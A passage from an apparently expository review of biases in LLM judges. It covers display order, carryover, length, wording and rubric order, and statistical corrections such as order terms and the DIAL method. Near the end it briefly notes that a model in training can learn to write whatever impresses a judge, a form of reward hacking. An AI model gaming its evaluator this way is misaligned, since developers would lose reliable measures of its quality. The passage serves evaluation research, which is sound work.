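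The two judges differ mainly in how they treat the first item. With Claude's settings, the model predicts that the judge will accept 91% of equally good items in first place and only 42% in second place, where they nearly always follow an accepted item. A random shuffle might put the best item first too rarely, and the Williams square prevents this. With Gemini's settings, the first item's disadvantage roughly matches the average effect of carryover on later items. The predicted acceptance rate therefore barely changes, from 66% in first place to about 69% afterwards, and the square has little to balance.

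Most of the benefit thus comes from putting each item first equally often. This benefit shrinks in longer lists, where the first position is a smaller share of all positions.

Fitting the model to randomly shuffled batches worked at least as well in most cases. With Claude's settings, it found the best item 49.6%, 51.3% and 50.9% of the time. Also using a Williams square helped little, because the model already accounts for position and the previous verdict. The square is still attractive because it requires nothing extra and a developer can use it without fitting a model.

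### Why more data can make a group comparison worse

Developers also compare groups of items, such as the answers from two versions of a model. They usually average the acceptance rates in each group and test whether the averages differ. In another simulation, Li and Ding gave two groups of 15 items the same average latent quality, but made the items in group A much more varied. A test at the usual 5% level should therefore find a difference about 5% of the time. Plain averaging found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and in 54.9% with 150.

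The cause is the curve that turns quality into a chance of acceptance. Suppose each group has two items and there is no carryover. Both items in group B have a quality of −0.5, so the judge accepts each 38% of the time. The items in group A have qualities of −1.77 and 0.77, which also average −0.5, but the judge accepts them 15% and 68% of the time, an average of 41%. Group A seems better by about three or four points because, on this part of the curve, raising an item's quality from −0.5 increases its chance of acceptance more than lowering it by the same amount reduces it.

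Adding batches does not reduce this difference, only the random error around it, so the test becomes more likely to indicate that the two groups differ. A Williams square does not help either, because the problem does not depend on which item follows which. The solution is to estimate the qualities with the model first and then average them. When Li and Ding did this, the standard test gave false positives in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations.

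Whether these results are false positives depends on what the developer wants to know. The judge does accept more items from group A, so the plain average is the right measure if acceptances matter most, as they might for a funder deciding how many proposals to support. It is misleading only as a measure of average latent quality. The simulation also uses an extreme case, in which quality varies more than ten times as much in one group as in the other. When the groups varied equally and one was better, the two methods detected the difference about equally often.

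Li and Ding also compared the methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each found links between terms in statistics papers, and the same three LLM judges decided whether each link was meaningful. The comparison covered 15 links found only by one technique and 15 found only by the other, in 160 shuffled batches. In an earlier study, human evaluators had preferred the newer technique. The results were:

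| Judge | Plain averaging | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the human evaluation | Agrees with the human evaluation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees with the human evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Contradicts the human evaluation | Inconclusive |

The model did better with two of the three judges. But this is one small example, and the human evaluation comes from the paper that introduced the newer technique, with Li as lead author. A separate set of human evaluators would make the test more convincing.

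### Starting each judgment afresh

A developer can keep earlier items from affecting an LLM judge's later judgments by making each judgment in a new call whose prompt contains no earlier items or verdicts. This makes the washout complete, which isn't possible with human tasters because they can't choose to forget the last sample.

A fresh context prevents carryover only if the software doesn't add old scores, labels or attempt numbers to the prompt. Every judgment in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment was a separate call, but earlier scores still had an effect because the prompt included them. A fresh context also doesn't remove position bias within a pair, since both responses must still appear in the same prompt.

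The main drawback of scoring items in separate calls is that each call repeats the instructions. Suppose there are 30 proposals of 400 tokens each and the instructions take 600 tokens. A single batch uses 12,600 input tokens, while 30 separate calls use 30,000, or 2.4 times as many. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens, the batch uses 17,000 and the separate calls use 162,000, more than nine times as many. The relative increase is largest when the items are short and the scoring rules are long.

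Batching saves fewer tokens once a developer repeats it to average out order effects. In the example with short instructions, three shuffled batches use more tokens than 30 separate calls. They give three verdicts on each proposal instead of one, but those verdicts still contain carryover.

Some evidence suggests that separate calls are also more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges check a response against a list of criteria, with either one call per criterion or one call for the whole list. Using a single call reduced accuracy, measured by agreement with the majority of three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. It also led the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, to mark more criteria as met, especially those early or midway through the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Each batch contained several questions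 about one response, so the results may not apply to batches of different responses.

Judging proposals one at a time also removes the shared standard. In a batch, the judge can compare each proposal with the others, which is useful when the aim is to pick the best few. Wang and Pananjady point out that a relative instruction like "choose the top 10%" also works for both strong and weak sets of candidates. A judge that sees one proposal at a time can't follow that instruction. It has only the written rules, and if they are vague, it may accept nearly everything.

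Developers can restore some of the standard of comparison by putting the same few reference examples in every prompt. The examples may still influence the verdict, but every item follows the same examples in the same order, so none gains an advantage from what precedes it. Alternatively, the judge can compare two responses in each fresh context. This gives each response something to be measured against, but developers must again decide which one to show first.

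## Should the two orders be averaged, inconsistent pairs dropped, or the order effect estimated?

Averaging the two orders is enough to show which of two items a judge prefers. When the size of the preference matters, estimating the order effect is better, because averaging shrinks the preference and dropping inconsistent pairs exaggerates it. Each remedy needs data from more than one display order, as standards for taste tests already require.

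### What the taste-test standards require

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1983), an international standard for paired comparison, requires the serving orders AB and BA to "appear an equal number of times" and to be assigned to tasters at random. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), from an American standards organisation, also requires organisers to balance the two orders across respondents. Everyone should taste in the same direction, such as left to right, so that the cup placed first is also tasted first.

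Balancing the tasting order makes a false preference much less likely. In a two-sided test of two drinks with 30 tasters, ISO's table requires 21 votes for a significant preference at the 5% level. Suppose the drinks are equally good but 82% of people choose whichever they taste first. If everyone tastes A first, A will get at least 21 votes about 96% of the time. If 15 people taste A first and 15 taste B first, one of the drinks will reach 21 votes only about 1% of the time.

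The ASTM and ISO standards both assign the two orders to different people, which amounts to averaging. ASTM advises organisers to test one pair of samples at a time, and its scope excludes replicated tests. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), still excludes them. ISO's 1983 text covers both preferences and differences in a single attribute, such as sweetness. The 2005 revision, which SIST's *Sensory analysis* (2007) reproduces for Slovenia, covers only attribute differences.

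These procedures test whether a preference exists. ASTM notes that its method does not directly measure how large the preference is. Leaderboards and reward models depend on that size, and for them the choice of remedy makes a difference.

### Three remedies for one pair

Suppose response A's latent quality is 0.5 above response B's, and the judge's order term is 1.5. The log-odds that A wins are:

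- 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 when A comes first, a win rate of 88.1%;
- 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 when A comes second, a win rate of 26.9%.

Without an order effect, A would win 62.2% of the time.

**Averaging the win rates** gives (88.1% + 26.9%)/2 = 57.5%. The log-odds of 57.5% are ln(0.575/0.425) ≈ 0.30, so the quality gap seems to be 0.30 instead of 0.5. The order effects don't cancel because coming first raises A's chance of winning by 26 percentage points, while coming second lowers it by 35. The increase is smaller because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens towards 100%. Counting each reversed pair as half a win for both responses, as Shi and colleagues did, gives the same 57.5%.

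**Dropping inconsistent pairs** means keeping only those where the same response wins in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent, their probabilities multiply:

- A wins twice with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237.
- B wins twice with probability 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087.

The analyst keeps 32% of the pairs, and A wins 0.237/0.324 = 73.1% of them. The log-odds of 73.1% are 1.0, exactly double the true gap. The doubling occurs because the odds of two independent wins multiply, which means their log-odds add:

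(0.5 + 1.5) + (0.5 − 1.5) = 2 × 0.5.

Dropping inconsistent pairs doubles the log-odds gap between the two responses, whatever the size of the order effect, because the order term cancels. If the true gap is 0.5, ordinary noise would make 47% of pairs inconsistent even for a judge with no position bias, and the remaining pairs would show a gap of 1.0.

Halving the log-odds would correct this if the verdicts are independent. The discarded pairs also provide information about the order effect. The first slot wins both times on 64.4% of all pairs and the second slot on 3.2%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.0, which is twice the order term.

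**Averaging the log-odds** gives (2.0 − 1.0)/2 = 0.5, which is the true gap. Half the difference between the two log-odds is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, which is the order term. Cai and colleagues prove that both results hold for any gap and any order term in this model.

| Remedy | Share of pairs kept | A's apparent win rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with A always first | 100% | 88.1% | 2.0 |
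| Average the win rates | 100% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Drop inconsistent pairs | 32% | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| Average the log-odds | 100% | 62.2% | 0.5 |

The figures for dropping pairs assume that the two verdicts on a pair are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt and answers in the same order, so its verdicts in a given order vary only because A's answer is better on some prompts than on others. If A wins a prompt from the second slot, it also wins from the first. With the same two win rates as before, A wins twice on 26.9% of prompts and B on 11.9%. The analyst now keeps 39% of the pairs and finds a gap of 0.81. Without an order effect, the analyst would keep every pair and find the true gap of 0.5.

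Dropping inconsistent pairs can leave the gap unchanged or as much as double it, depending on how strongly the two verdicts are linked. Without knowing the strength of that link, an analyst can't choose the right correction. The two averages avoid this problem because they use only the win rate in each order.

### When averaging is enough

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging an item's win rates from the two orders never changes which item comes out ahead, if the order term is the same for both orders of a pair. Equal items average exactly 50%, and the better item always averages above 50%.

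Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, provide a test of this with known answers. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each set had exactly five answers with no false statements. LLM judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers checked how many of the five best answers ended up in the top five when they ignored order and fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Here are seven of the 15 judges:

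| Judge | Order term | First answer's chance if both are equal | Share of the five best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 100% |

The two largest Claude models have order terms close to the 1.5 in the worked example, yet their top five was correct every time. A large position bias does little harm to a ranking when every pair appears in both orders and the best items are clearly better than the rest. However, Opus judged only one set of answers and Sonnet only three.

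Averaging causes more trouble when the size of the quality gaps matters, because it doesn't shrink them all by the same proportion. Suppose three items have qualities of 3, 1.5 and 0, and the order term is 1.5. After averaging, each gap of 1.5 looks like 0.98, so the best and worst items should be 1.95 apart, but comparing them directly gives an apparent gap of 2.23. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three results. Cai and colleagues prove that this almost always happens when there is an order effect and three items have all been compared with each other.

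The mismatch may be small in practice. When all the gaps are small, averaging multiplies each by nearly the same factor (about 0.60 for an order term of 1.5), so the scores stay nearly in proportion although their scale is wrong. Combining judges is riskier. If one judge has no order effect and another has an order term of 1.5, their averaged verdicts on the worked example will show gaps of 0.5 and 0.30 respectively. The judges will seem to disagree about how much better A is, even though their underlying preferences are identical.

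### Adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model

Averaging log-odds requires a win rate in each order, but most datasets have only one verdict per order. A single verdict gives a win rate of 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. If the judge's software reports the probability the judge gave each answer, an analyst can convert those probabilities to log-odds and average them. Otherwise, the analyst has to pool many pairs in a statistical model.

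Cai and colleagues trace the usual model to a 1977 paper by the statisticians R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver. It adds one number, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that the first-shown item wins = q_first − q_second + k.

Here q is latent quality. A positive k favours the first slot, and a negative k favours the second. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds. In the worked example, A's quality alone gives it odds of 1.65 to 1, and the order term multiplies the odds of the first-shown item by e^1.5 ≈ 4.48. A's odds are therefore 7.39 to 1 when it comes first and 0.37 to 1 when it comes second.

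Cattelan describes the same idea in sport, where a team's chance of winning depends on both teams' strength and on who plays at home. Like the home ground, the display slot belongs to the particular comparison and not to either item, so an analyst can estimate its effect separately from quality.

The model fits k together with the quality scores, so that it also predicts the right number of wins for the first slot. If the first slot wins far more often than the quality scores alone would predict, the fit can raise k instead of raising the scores of items that came first more often.

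### Estimating order when each pair appears once

Showing a pair in both orders is the simplest way, but not the only one, to meet Cai and colleagues' condition for telling quality and the order term apart. The condition requires that a chain of comparisons link all the items, and that at least one loop of comparisons be unbalanced in order. Going round an unbalanced loop, the number of steps from the item shown first to the item shown second differs from the number of steps the other way.

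For example, suppose A, B and C have qualities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the order term is 1.5, and the earlier letter always comes first. The log-odds that the first item wins are:

- 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 for A against B;
- 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 for B against C;
- 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 for A against C.

In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the first two numbers would add up to the third, but here they add up to 4.0 instead of 2.5. The excess of 1.5 is the order term. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so this loop passes the test. Any loop of three will pass, whatever the display orders, because three terms that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

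Some common designs fail the test. Comparing every model only with the same baseline creates no loops, unless a pair appears in both orders. A design with many loops can also fail. Suppose a developer compares every new model with every old one and always shows the new one first. Each loop then alternates between new and old models, so the ones cancel, and an order term of 1.5 would produce the same votes as an extra 1.5 of quality for every new model.

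Estimating an order term from a loop of three also relies heavily on assuming that quality gaps add up. If the judge values different things in different comparisons, A might beat B and B might beat C without A having the expected lead over C. The fitted order term would absorb some of that mismatch. Showing the same pair in both orders measures the effect more directly, because the items are the same in each comparison.

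Many preference datasets have no loops between responses because each response appears in only one comparison, with one other response. Cai and colleagues address this by treating the model that wrote a response as the item, which links the comparisons across prompts. This works for ranking models, but it doesn't correct the verdict on any particular pair of responses.

### DIAL with a lopsided display order

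Cai and colleagues propose DIAL, which gives each LLM judge its own order term and finds the ranking that the judges share after removing those terms. It then uses a limited number of human votes to adjust that ranking towards human preferences.

The researchers collected about 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three collections of model responses with human preference labels. Eighteen judges had openly available weights and three were commercial models. The researchers excluded one other judge because it called ties more than half the time on every dataset.

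The researchers tested DIAL on data dominated by one display order. They took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept all their verdicts in one order but only 5% in the other, then used the results to predict human choices they had set aside. Predictions from a method that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse, while DIAL's stayed stable on all three datasets. DIAL's predictions also stayed stable after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of content.

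In simulations testing DIAL, four judges compared ten items, and the same item in each pair came first 75% of the time. After 20,000 comparisons, DIAL's estimated order terms had a typical error of 0.039, compared with 0.68 when assuming no order effect. The simulated judges followed DIAL's own formula, so real judges' order effects are likely to be harder to correct.

DIAL does not include an order term for human voters, so if they favoured a position, their bias would remain in the preferences that DIAL treats as its target. This matters most for PandaLM, where the original display order was one-sided. Good predictions of human choices there could partly reflect human position bias.

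Estimating the order effect has the clearest advantage when display orders are uneven, as they may be in a dataset a developer has inherited, because simple averaging isn't available there. The results don't show that it greatly improves on averaging when the orders are balanced.

### Why length is harder to separate than order

An order term can remove position bias, but Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate a similar term for a judge's preference for long answers, because an answer's length, unlike its slot, is the same in every comparison.

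Suppose a judge prefers long answers to short ones by 1.0 log-odds. The long answers could be better by 1.0, or they could be equally good and the judge may favor length, or the preference could be any mixture of the two. The model predicts the same votes in every case, so more votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers confirmed this with real verdicts from four LLM judges. They fixed the length preference at different values, refitted everything else and measured how much the fit worsened. The fit didn't change in any of the 48 datasets, even the largest, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. A program that reports "length-corrected" scores from such data has to base the correction on an assumption, typically that quality and length are unrelated.

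The solution is to show the same content in a short and a long version and give both the same quality score. When the two versions are compared, quality cancels out and only the length preference and the order term remain. Swapping the order then separates those two. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the data strongly favoured some values of the length preference over others: the log-likelihood varied by 172.7 nats across them, where it had previously varied by 0.0000.

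This design assumes that the two versions are equally good. Xu and colleagues lengthened the answers with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content, so the assumption is reasonable in their test. In ordinary writing, a longer explanation may help the reader, and the model would then count the improvement as bias.

For the five capable judges that most favoured long answers, counting wins and taking a majority vote over the two orders each found 61% of the best answers on average, while adjusting for length found 85%. The adjustment worked because the researchers had made length unrelated to quality. In SummEval, a set of real summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and a length correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

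### Judging one pair twice or two pairs once

Suppose a developer can collect 2,000 judgments to compare models A and B. The judge could compare 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders, or 2,000 pairs once each, with A first in half of them. If every judgment were independent, both plans would measure the quality gap equally well.

Two verdicts on the same answers tend to agree, so the second adds less information than a verdict on a new pair. In the extreme case, a judge with no order effect and no randomness would give the same verdict both times, so 2,000 judgments would give no more information than 1,000. For the judge in the earlier example that never varies on a repeated prompt and has an order term of 1.5, judging each pair in both orders makes the variance of the average win rate about 21% higher than using the same number of judgments on new pairs.

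Judging each pair in both orders does help measure position bias. Differences between prompts affect both verdicts, so each pair serves as its own control. With the same judge, double judging lowers the variance of the estimated difference between the two orders by about 21%.

A sensible compromise is to judge a random sample of pairs in both orders and randomise the order of the rest, as Watts and colleagues did with a 10% sample. In the worked example, judging 500 pairs in both orders would be enough to estimate the order term to within about 0.17, assuming independent verdicts. With 10,000 pairs in total, that adds 5% to the number of judgments instead of 100%. Randomising the rest still matters because, if A always came first there, any error in the order term would become an error in the estimated quality gap.

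Correcting for order does not recover the precision lost to the bias. When a judge picks the first slot nearly every time, each judgment gives little information about quality. Estimating the gap in the worked example takes about 1.7 times as many judgments as with a judge that has no order effect. A judgment is most informative when the two items are nearly equally likely to be picked. In the example, putting A in the less favoured second slot gives almost twice as much information per judgment as putting it first. Xu and colleagues' method for choosing comparisons uses this to select which item to show first as well as which pair to compare.

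The number of extra judgments needed for double judging also grows quickly with the number of items. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, note that comparing every pair of n sounds takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments. For 32 sounds, that is 496 judgments in one order and 992 in both. In their simulations, methods that paired sounds with similar estimated scores usually ranked them more accurately than random pairing did with the same number of judgments. But the simulated listeners made only random errors and had no position bias. Real judges reverse their preferences most often on close pairs, so a method that concentrates on those pairs also needs to control presentation order.

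### Why a person's second look is not independent

Cattelan notes that verdicts can be treated as independent when a different person makes each comparison, but that several verdicts from one person are likely to be related. Someone whose personal taste favors A will probably choose it again. Suppose 100 people each give two verdicts, 60% prefer A, and everyone repeats their choice. The standard error of A's share is 4.9 percentage points, because there are still only 100 people's opinions. Treating the verdicts as 200 independent votes would give 3.5 points and make the result look too certain.

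People may also remember the pair and repeat their first verdict. The taste-test standards avoid both problems by assigning the two orders to different people, which requires no extra judgments.

An LLM judge in a fresh call has no access to its first verdict, but its two verdicts are still related because the same model reads the same text, and the same detail may affect both. Cai and colleagues account for this by treating all of a judge's verdicts on the same two models as one cluster when they calculate margins of error. In their simulations with related verdicts, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals that assumed independence became too narrow as the number of LLM verdicts grew.

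### Where a constant order term fails

A single order term assumes that coming first has the same effect on every pair. That assumption fails if the judge gives the two slots unequal weights or favours one slot only when it is undecided. An order term estimated on essays may also be wrong for code.

Cai and colleagues ran a simulation in which the order effect varied randomly between pairs, but still fitted one order term per judge. As the standard deviation of the variation rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in the order terms rose from 0.039 to 0.114. Agreement with the true human ranking, where 1 means identical order, fell from 0.972 to 0.928. DIAL still did better than using the 800 human votes alone, which scored 0.894. A constant term can therefore be useful even when it is only roughly right, although the variation in this simulation was unrelated to quality.

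The correction is least useful for a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. If the order term is +1.5 on half the pairs and −1.5 on the other half, the fitted term will be close to zero and correct almost nothing, even though order affects every verdict. Judging each pair in both orders still works, because averaging the two results offsets that pair's own order effect.

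Cai and colleagues' formula also has no outcome for ties, so they left out the 7% to 11% of LLM judgments that were ties. Counting ties as half a win for each side led to the same broad conclusions. But a judge may call more ties in one order than in the other, and a model with only wins and losses can't represent that.

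## How do the wording and format of the question change the verdict?

The verdict on the same items can depend on the wording of the instruction, the order of the rubric, whether the question asks for the better or the worse item, and whether it asks for single scores or a comparison. Shuffling the rubric evens out the effect of its order, much as shuffling the items does for display order. The effect of wording is harder to correct because no version of a question is neutral.

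### Equivalent wordings of the instruction

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of ten questions. Each model judged each pair 20 times with one prompt and 20 times with a second prompt intended to have the same meaning. The answer that won most often differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question.

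Twenty cases is a tiny sample. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also gave step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. Yagubyan did not rerun the first prompt to see how often its own majority would change, so noise may explain some of the five changes, especially where the votes were nearly even.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a much larger test with five judge models, 12 datasets and five wordings of each instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when verdicts always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89, while using the five wordings gave 0.40 on average. Verdicts were most consistent when judges checked whether an answer was faithful to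 its evidence (0.69) and least consistent when they rated the general quality of a dialogue response (0.26).

Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. In one pair of prompts, one asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A muddled response that a patient reader can work out would pass the first but fail the second. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, which is high but allows for some differences in meaning.

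Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to ten freelancers, whose kappa was 0.80. The paper describes its human figures as normalised to run from 0 to 1. If that means rescaling from kappa's usual range of −1 to 1, the unnormalised kappa would be 0.60, and the gap between people and models would be half as large.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) controls for noise more strictly. It gave each item to 25 judges four times, twice with each of two wordings, and subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. The wordings differ very little. For example, judges had to say whether a statement was "factually correct" in one prompt and "accurate" in its partner.

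Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but only two of the drops passed the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It was still the largest when the researchers collapsed the five scores into two.

Such a test can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one of the factuality prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

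Rewording a question can change individual verdicts without changing the overall ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" and found that GPT-4o's preference rankings stayed consistent. A ranking pools many verdicts, so scattered changes can cancel out, but not if one wording consistently favours a certain kind of answer.

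### Asking which is better or which is worse

If a judge picks summary A as more coherent than summary B, it should pick B when asked which is less coherent. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked both questions of ten models that are now several generations old. The share of pairs on which a model correctly reversed its answer ranged from 48.9% (Llama-3-8B) to 84.9% (DeepSeek-chat-v2), compared with 50% expected from random answers.

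A judge may fail this test because it overlooked the word "worse", because its answers vary even when the question stays the same, or because it tends to pick whichever response comes first. Position bias is therefore hard to separate from the effect of asking for the better or worse response, but a developer can use the two together to learn what kind of position bias a judge has.

In the previous section's worked example, the quality gap is 0.5 in favour of A, the order term is 1.5 and A is shown first, so the judge picks A as the better response 88% of the time. If the order term is a tendency to answer "the first", it also applies when the judge is asked which response is worse. The log-odds of naming A as worse are then −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, a probability of 73%. If A instead seems better because it comes first, the log-odds are −(0.5 + 1.5) = −2.0, a probability of 12%. The two explanations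 therefore predict very different answers to the second question, provided that the judge applies "worse" as reliably as "better".

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models factual questions such as which of two cities has the larger population, then asked which has the smaller one. Accuracy tended to fall when the question asked for the smaller item. This gap narrowed as model size increased and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

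Model size gives less protection when models judge images. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), judges checked whether generated pictures met stated requirements. Six of the judges lost between 7.8 and 18.8 points of agreement when negative requirements appeared in negated form, and the two largest lost 7.8 and 16.9. A judge's answer should always flip when an affirmative question is negated, but Qwen3-VL-32B's answer flipped for only 77.5% of the elements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's for 40.7%.

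The error may arise when the model turns its judgment into an answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a way to read a judgment from a model's internal representations. The researchers negated the question or reversed what the answers meant, then scored how well verdicts still separated correct cases from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The score fell by 0.127 on average for the stated verdict, but by only 0.024 for the internal judgment.

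Comparative words in a question can also bias the answer towards the word used. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 arithmetic problems about whether one person's total was more than, less than or equal to another's. Models wrongly answered "more" more often when the question included that word, and "less" and "equal" had similar effects. With "equal" in the prompt, some models wrongly answered "equal" on up to 94% of the problems where the totals differed. The problems tested arithmetic, not judgments of quality, but the results are a reason to prefer "Which response is better?" to "Is response A better?", which mentions only one possible verdict.

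Survey researchers have long known that people, too, answer differently depending on whether they are asked if a government should "forbid" something or "allow" it.

### The order of criteria and score options

A rubric that lists its scores from 1 to 5 resembles a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this by showing six judges the same rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each place. An unbiased judge would choose the score in any given place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

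Balancing, or averaging over the ten orders, removes this bias but doesn't always bring the scores closer to people's. The researchers compared it with ten readings of the rubric in its ordinary order, so that both methods used the same number of calls. For GPT-OSS-20B, balancing raised the correlation with human scores by 0.075 on stories and 0.083 on summaries. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gains were about 0.02, and the gain on stories could have been due to chance. The paper concludes that balancing improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. It doesn't correct a judge's other disagreements with people.

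Ten random orders of the options did about as well as ten exactly balanced ones, and for the judges that benefited, five orders gave about 85% of the improvement. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and order moved one criterion's average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale.

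The paper also reports that the top-scoring of four responses changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when the researchers switched from the ordinary order to the balanced average. Bias is probably not the only cause, since even the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Repeated readings in one order give mostly whole-number scores, so responses often tie for first place. Averaging over different orders gives fractions that break those ties.

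### Scoring one response or comparing two

Comparing two responses directly makes an LLM judge more sensitive to differences between them, including differences that shouldn't count. LLM judges already tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that direct comparison amplifies such preferences. They tested judges on 319 deceptive pairs, in which one response looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction, and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives agreement with human preferences:

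| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored singly | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did worse than scoring in every result for the deceptive pairs and better in every result for the ordinary pairs, although GPT-4o lost only two points on the deceptive pairs. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. For the deceptive pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which almost never produces a tie. For the ordinary pairs, they used the single score the judge wrote down, and ties count against scoring whenever people had a preference.

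Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested style more directly. They took pairs of responses that a judge had already evaluated, rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. Across four open-weight judges, the verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses directly and 9% when it scored each one separately.

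This is good evidence that style sways comparisons, but the 9% partly reflects how coarse single scores are. On another set of responses, designed to be equal in quality, single scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of pairs, while comparison produced ties on 2% to 7%. Ties were correct there, but a method that mostly returns ties will also miss real differences in quality.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. With separate scoring, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. With direct comparison, 3.9% tied. On a scale from 0% (picking at random) to 100% (always picking the better response), separate scoring reached 21.1% and direct comparison 61.2%.

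GPT-5 gave both responses the same single score in some pairs, and in 3,662 of these ties the reference scores favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it named a winner in nearly all of these 3,662 pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its single scores did not show. The advantage of direct comparison may be smaller elsewhere, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs were very easy and the gains were less consistent when the choice was among four responses.

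The two lines of evidence are compatible. If two answers deserve 8.1 and 7.8, a judge that scores in whole numbers gives both an 8. Comparing the two answers directly can reveal the 0.3 difference, whether it comes from a correct detail or a confident tone. Comparison is therefore the better choice for ordinary answers that differ slightly in quality. It is riskier when a model has learned to write whatever impresses the judge, which can happen during training.

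Jeong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the judge analyses each response separately, then compares them using those analyses. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with single scoring. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by about three points. The approach makes sense because in 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the weaknesses of the response the judge chose.

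### Screen layout and question order in human labelling

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, showed how much the layout of a task can change human labels. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of the same task, which was to say whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The 3,000 tweets and the definitions were the same in every version:

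| Layout | Called offensive | Called hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
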